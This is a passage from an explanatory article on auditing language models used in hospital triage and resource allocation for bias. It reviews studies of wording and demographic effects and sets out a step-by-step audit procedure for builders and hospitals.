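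The models' answers also varied with who was making the decision. Compared with cases decided by a committee, three GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of putting the patient's own wishes first when an individual decided, and 3.7 times the odds when a medical team decided. Which model answered made almost no difference. But Zhao and colleagues compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, so part of the effect may come from other differences between the cases. And since 324 of the answers on justice came from committee cases and only 33 from the others, the study can't show whether a committee makes models favour justice. A hospital can test this on its own advisor by changing only the words "ethics committee" to "doctor" in a case.

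Small changes in wording matter outside medicine too. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models to judge shares of a pirate treasure. The models applied different ideas of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable than when asked whether to swap it. The newest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched human judgements less well than a much smaller one.

### Which models researchers have tested

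| Study | Models | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 | One fact often dominates, and coin tosses are rare |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and 4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 | Race and sex change urgency in five of the seven, in different ways |
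| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 4.1, 5 and OSS-20B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek-V3 | Equal shares beat need |
| Gandhi and Balas | GPT-5 chat model, October 2025 | Favours minority patients, penalises status |
| Wong | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | Poorer patients go to the emergency room more often |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Always picks Candidate A between equal nurses |
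| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | Most choose at random and set blame aside |

The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2026, and companies have released others since. These results give no reason to expect the next version to behave like the last. GPT-4o rated American Indian patients as least urgent, and a year later a GPT-5 model chose Indigenous patients four times out of five, though the two tasks were different. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* notes that most audits reach commercial models through a service whose underlying version can change without notice. A hospital can use a published audit to decide what to look for, but it has to test the model it will run.

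### A procedure for builders and auditors

The safest design gives the language model as little of the allocation as possible.

1. **State the aim.** Before choosing a model, write down the outcome to predict, the weight for disadvantage, who qualifies for it and how to break ties. "Be fair" is not an aim that anyone can check.
2. **Keep prediction apart from weighting.** Let the language model pull clinical facts out of the notes, such as a patient's usual creatinine level. Let a separate, tested model predict survival. Then let a short program apply the weight, sort the patients and draw lots.
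3. **Swap personal details.** Change one at a time in matched cases, including clues such as postcodes and names. Add details that nobody expects to matter, such as donations or dress.
4. **Swap the order.** Run every pair both ways round, and change the labels and the example answer too.
5. **Vary the question.** Offer a lottery as an answer, and change who is said to be deciding.
6. **Log everything.** Record the model version, the prompt, the forecasts, the weight and the result, and repeat the tests after every update.

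Step 2 removes most of the opportunity for a hidden weight, because the language model never compares patients. It also doesn't need to see a patient's race, job or address. The hospital wants the address to count only in the published weight, so only the program that applies the weight needs to read it. Gandhi and Balas similarly recommend limiting such models to clinical inputs and removing details like donor status. But doctors' notes are full of social clues, and Lee and colleagues warn that demographic facts sometimes carry real clinical information, so deleting them can make a forecast worse. The hospital still needs to run the swap tests on the facts that the model extracts. If the model records a milder illness for a homeless patient than for a housed patient with otherwise identical notes, the hospital will apply the published weight to a wrong forecast.

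An auditor should also measure the size of any hidden weight, using cases where the patients would not benefit equally. Suppose a better-off patient has an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator, and the auditor gradually lowers the chance of a patient from a deprived area. If the model still picks the second patient at 70% but switches to the first at 60%, it is multiplying the second patient's chance by a weight between about 1.14 and 1.33. The hospital can compare that range with the weight it meant to use. None of the audits in the table does this, so they show which patients a model favors when expected benefits are equal, but not how many lives it would give up to favor them.

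A test with too few repetitions can miss real effects. With 30 answers for each version, Gemini's 11-point gap between rich and poor ZIP codes would have been about the size of the random variation. The gap was clear with 900 answers on each side. Averages can also hide effects, since a model that raises some poor patients' priority and lowers others' may show no net change. To avoid this, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which covers ten models that hospitals can run on their own machines, counts shifts towards more urgent and less urgent care separately.

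A system in which one model checks another still needs testing. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) raises the possibility that dividing a decision among several AI agents, one of them a reviewer, only makes the bias harder to locate. The auditor should therefore run the swaps on the whole system, from the patient's notes to the final list, as well as on each part.

The results then have to go to whoever chose the published weight, such as a hospital board, a state health department or a public committee. If an audit finds a hidden weight of 1.2 in favour of patients from deprived areas, an engineer should not decide alone whether to remove it. Whoever chose the published weight should also hear appeals, and decide in advance how far from that weight an audit result must be before they withdraw the advisor.
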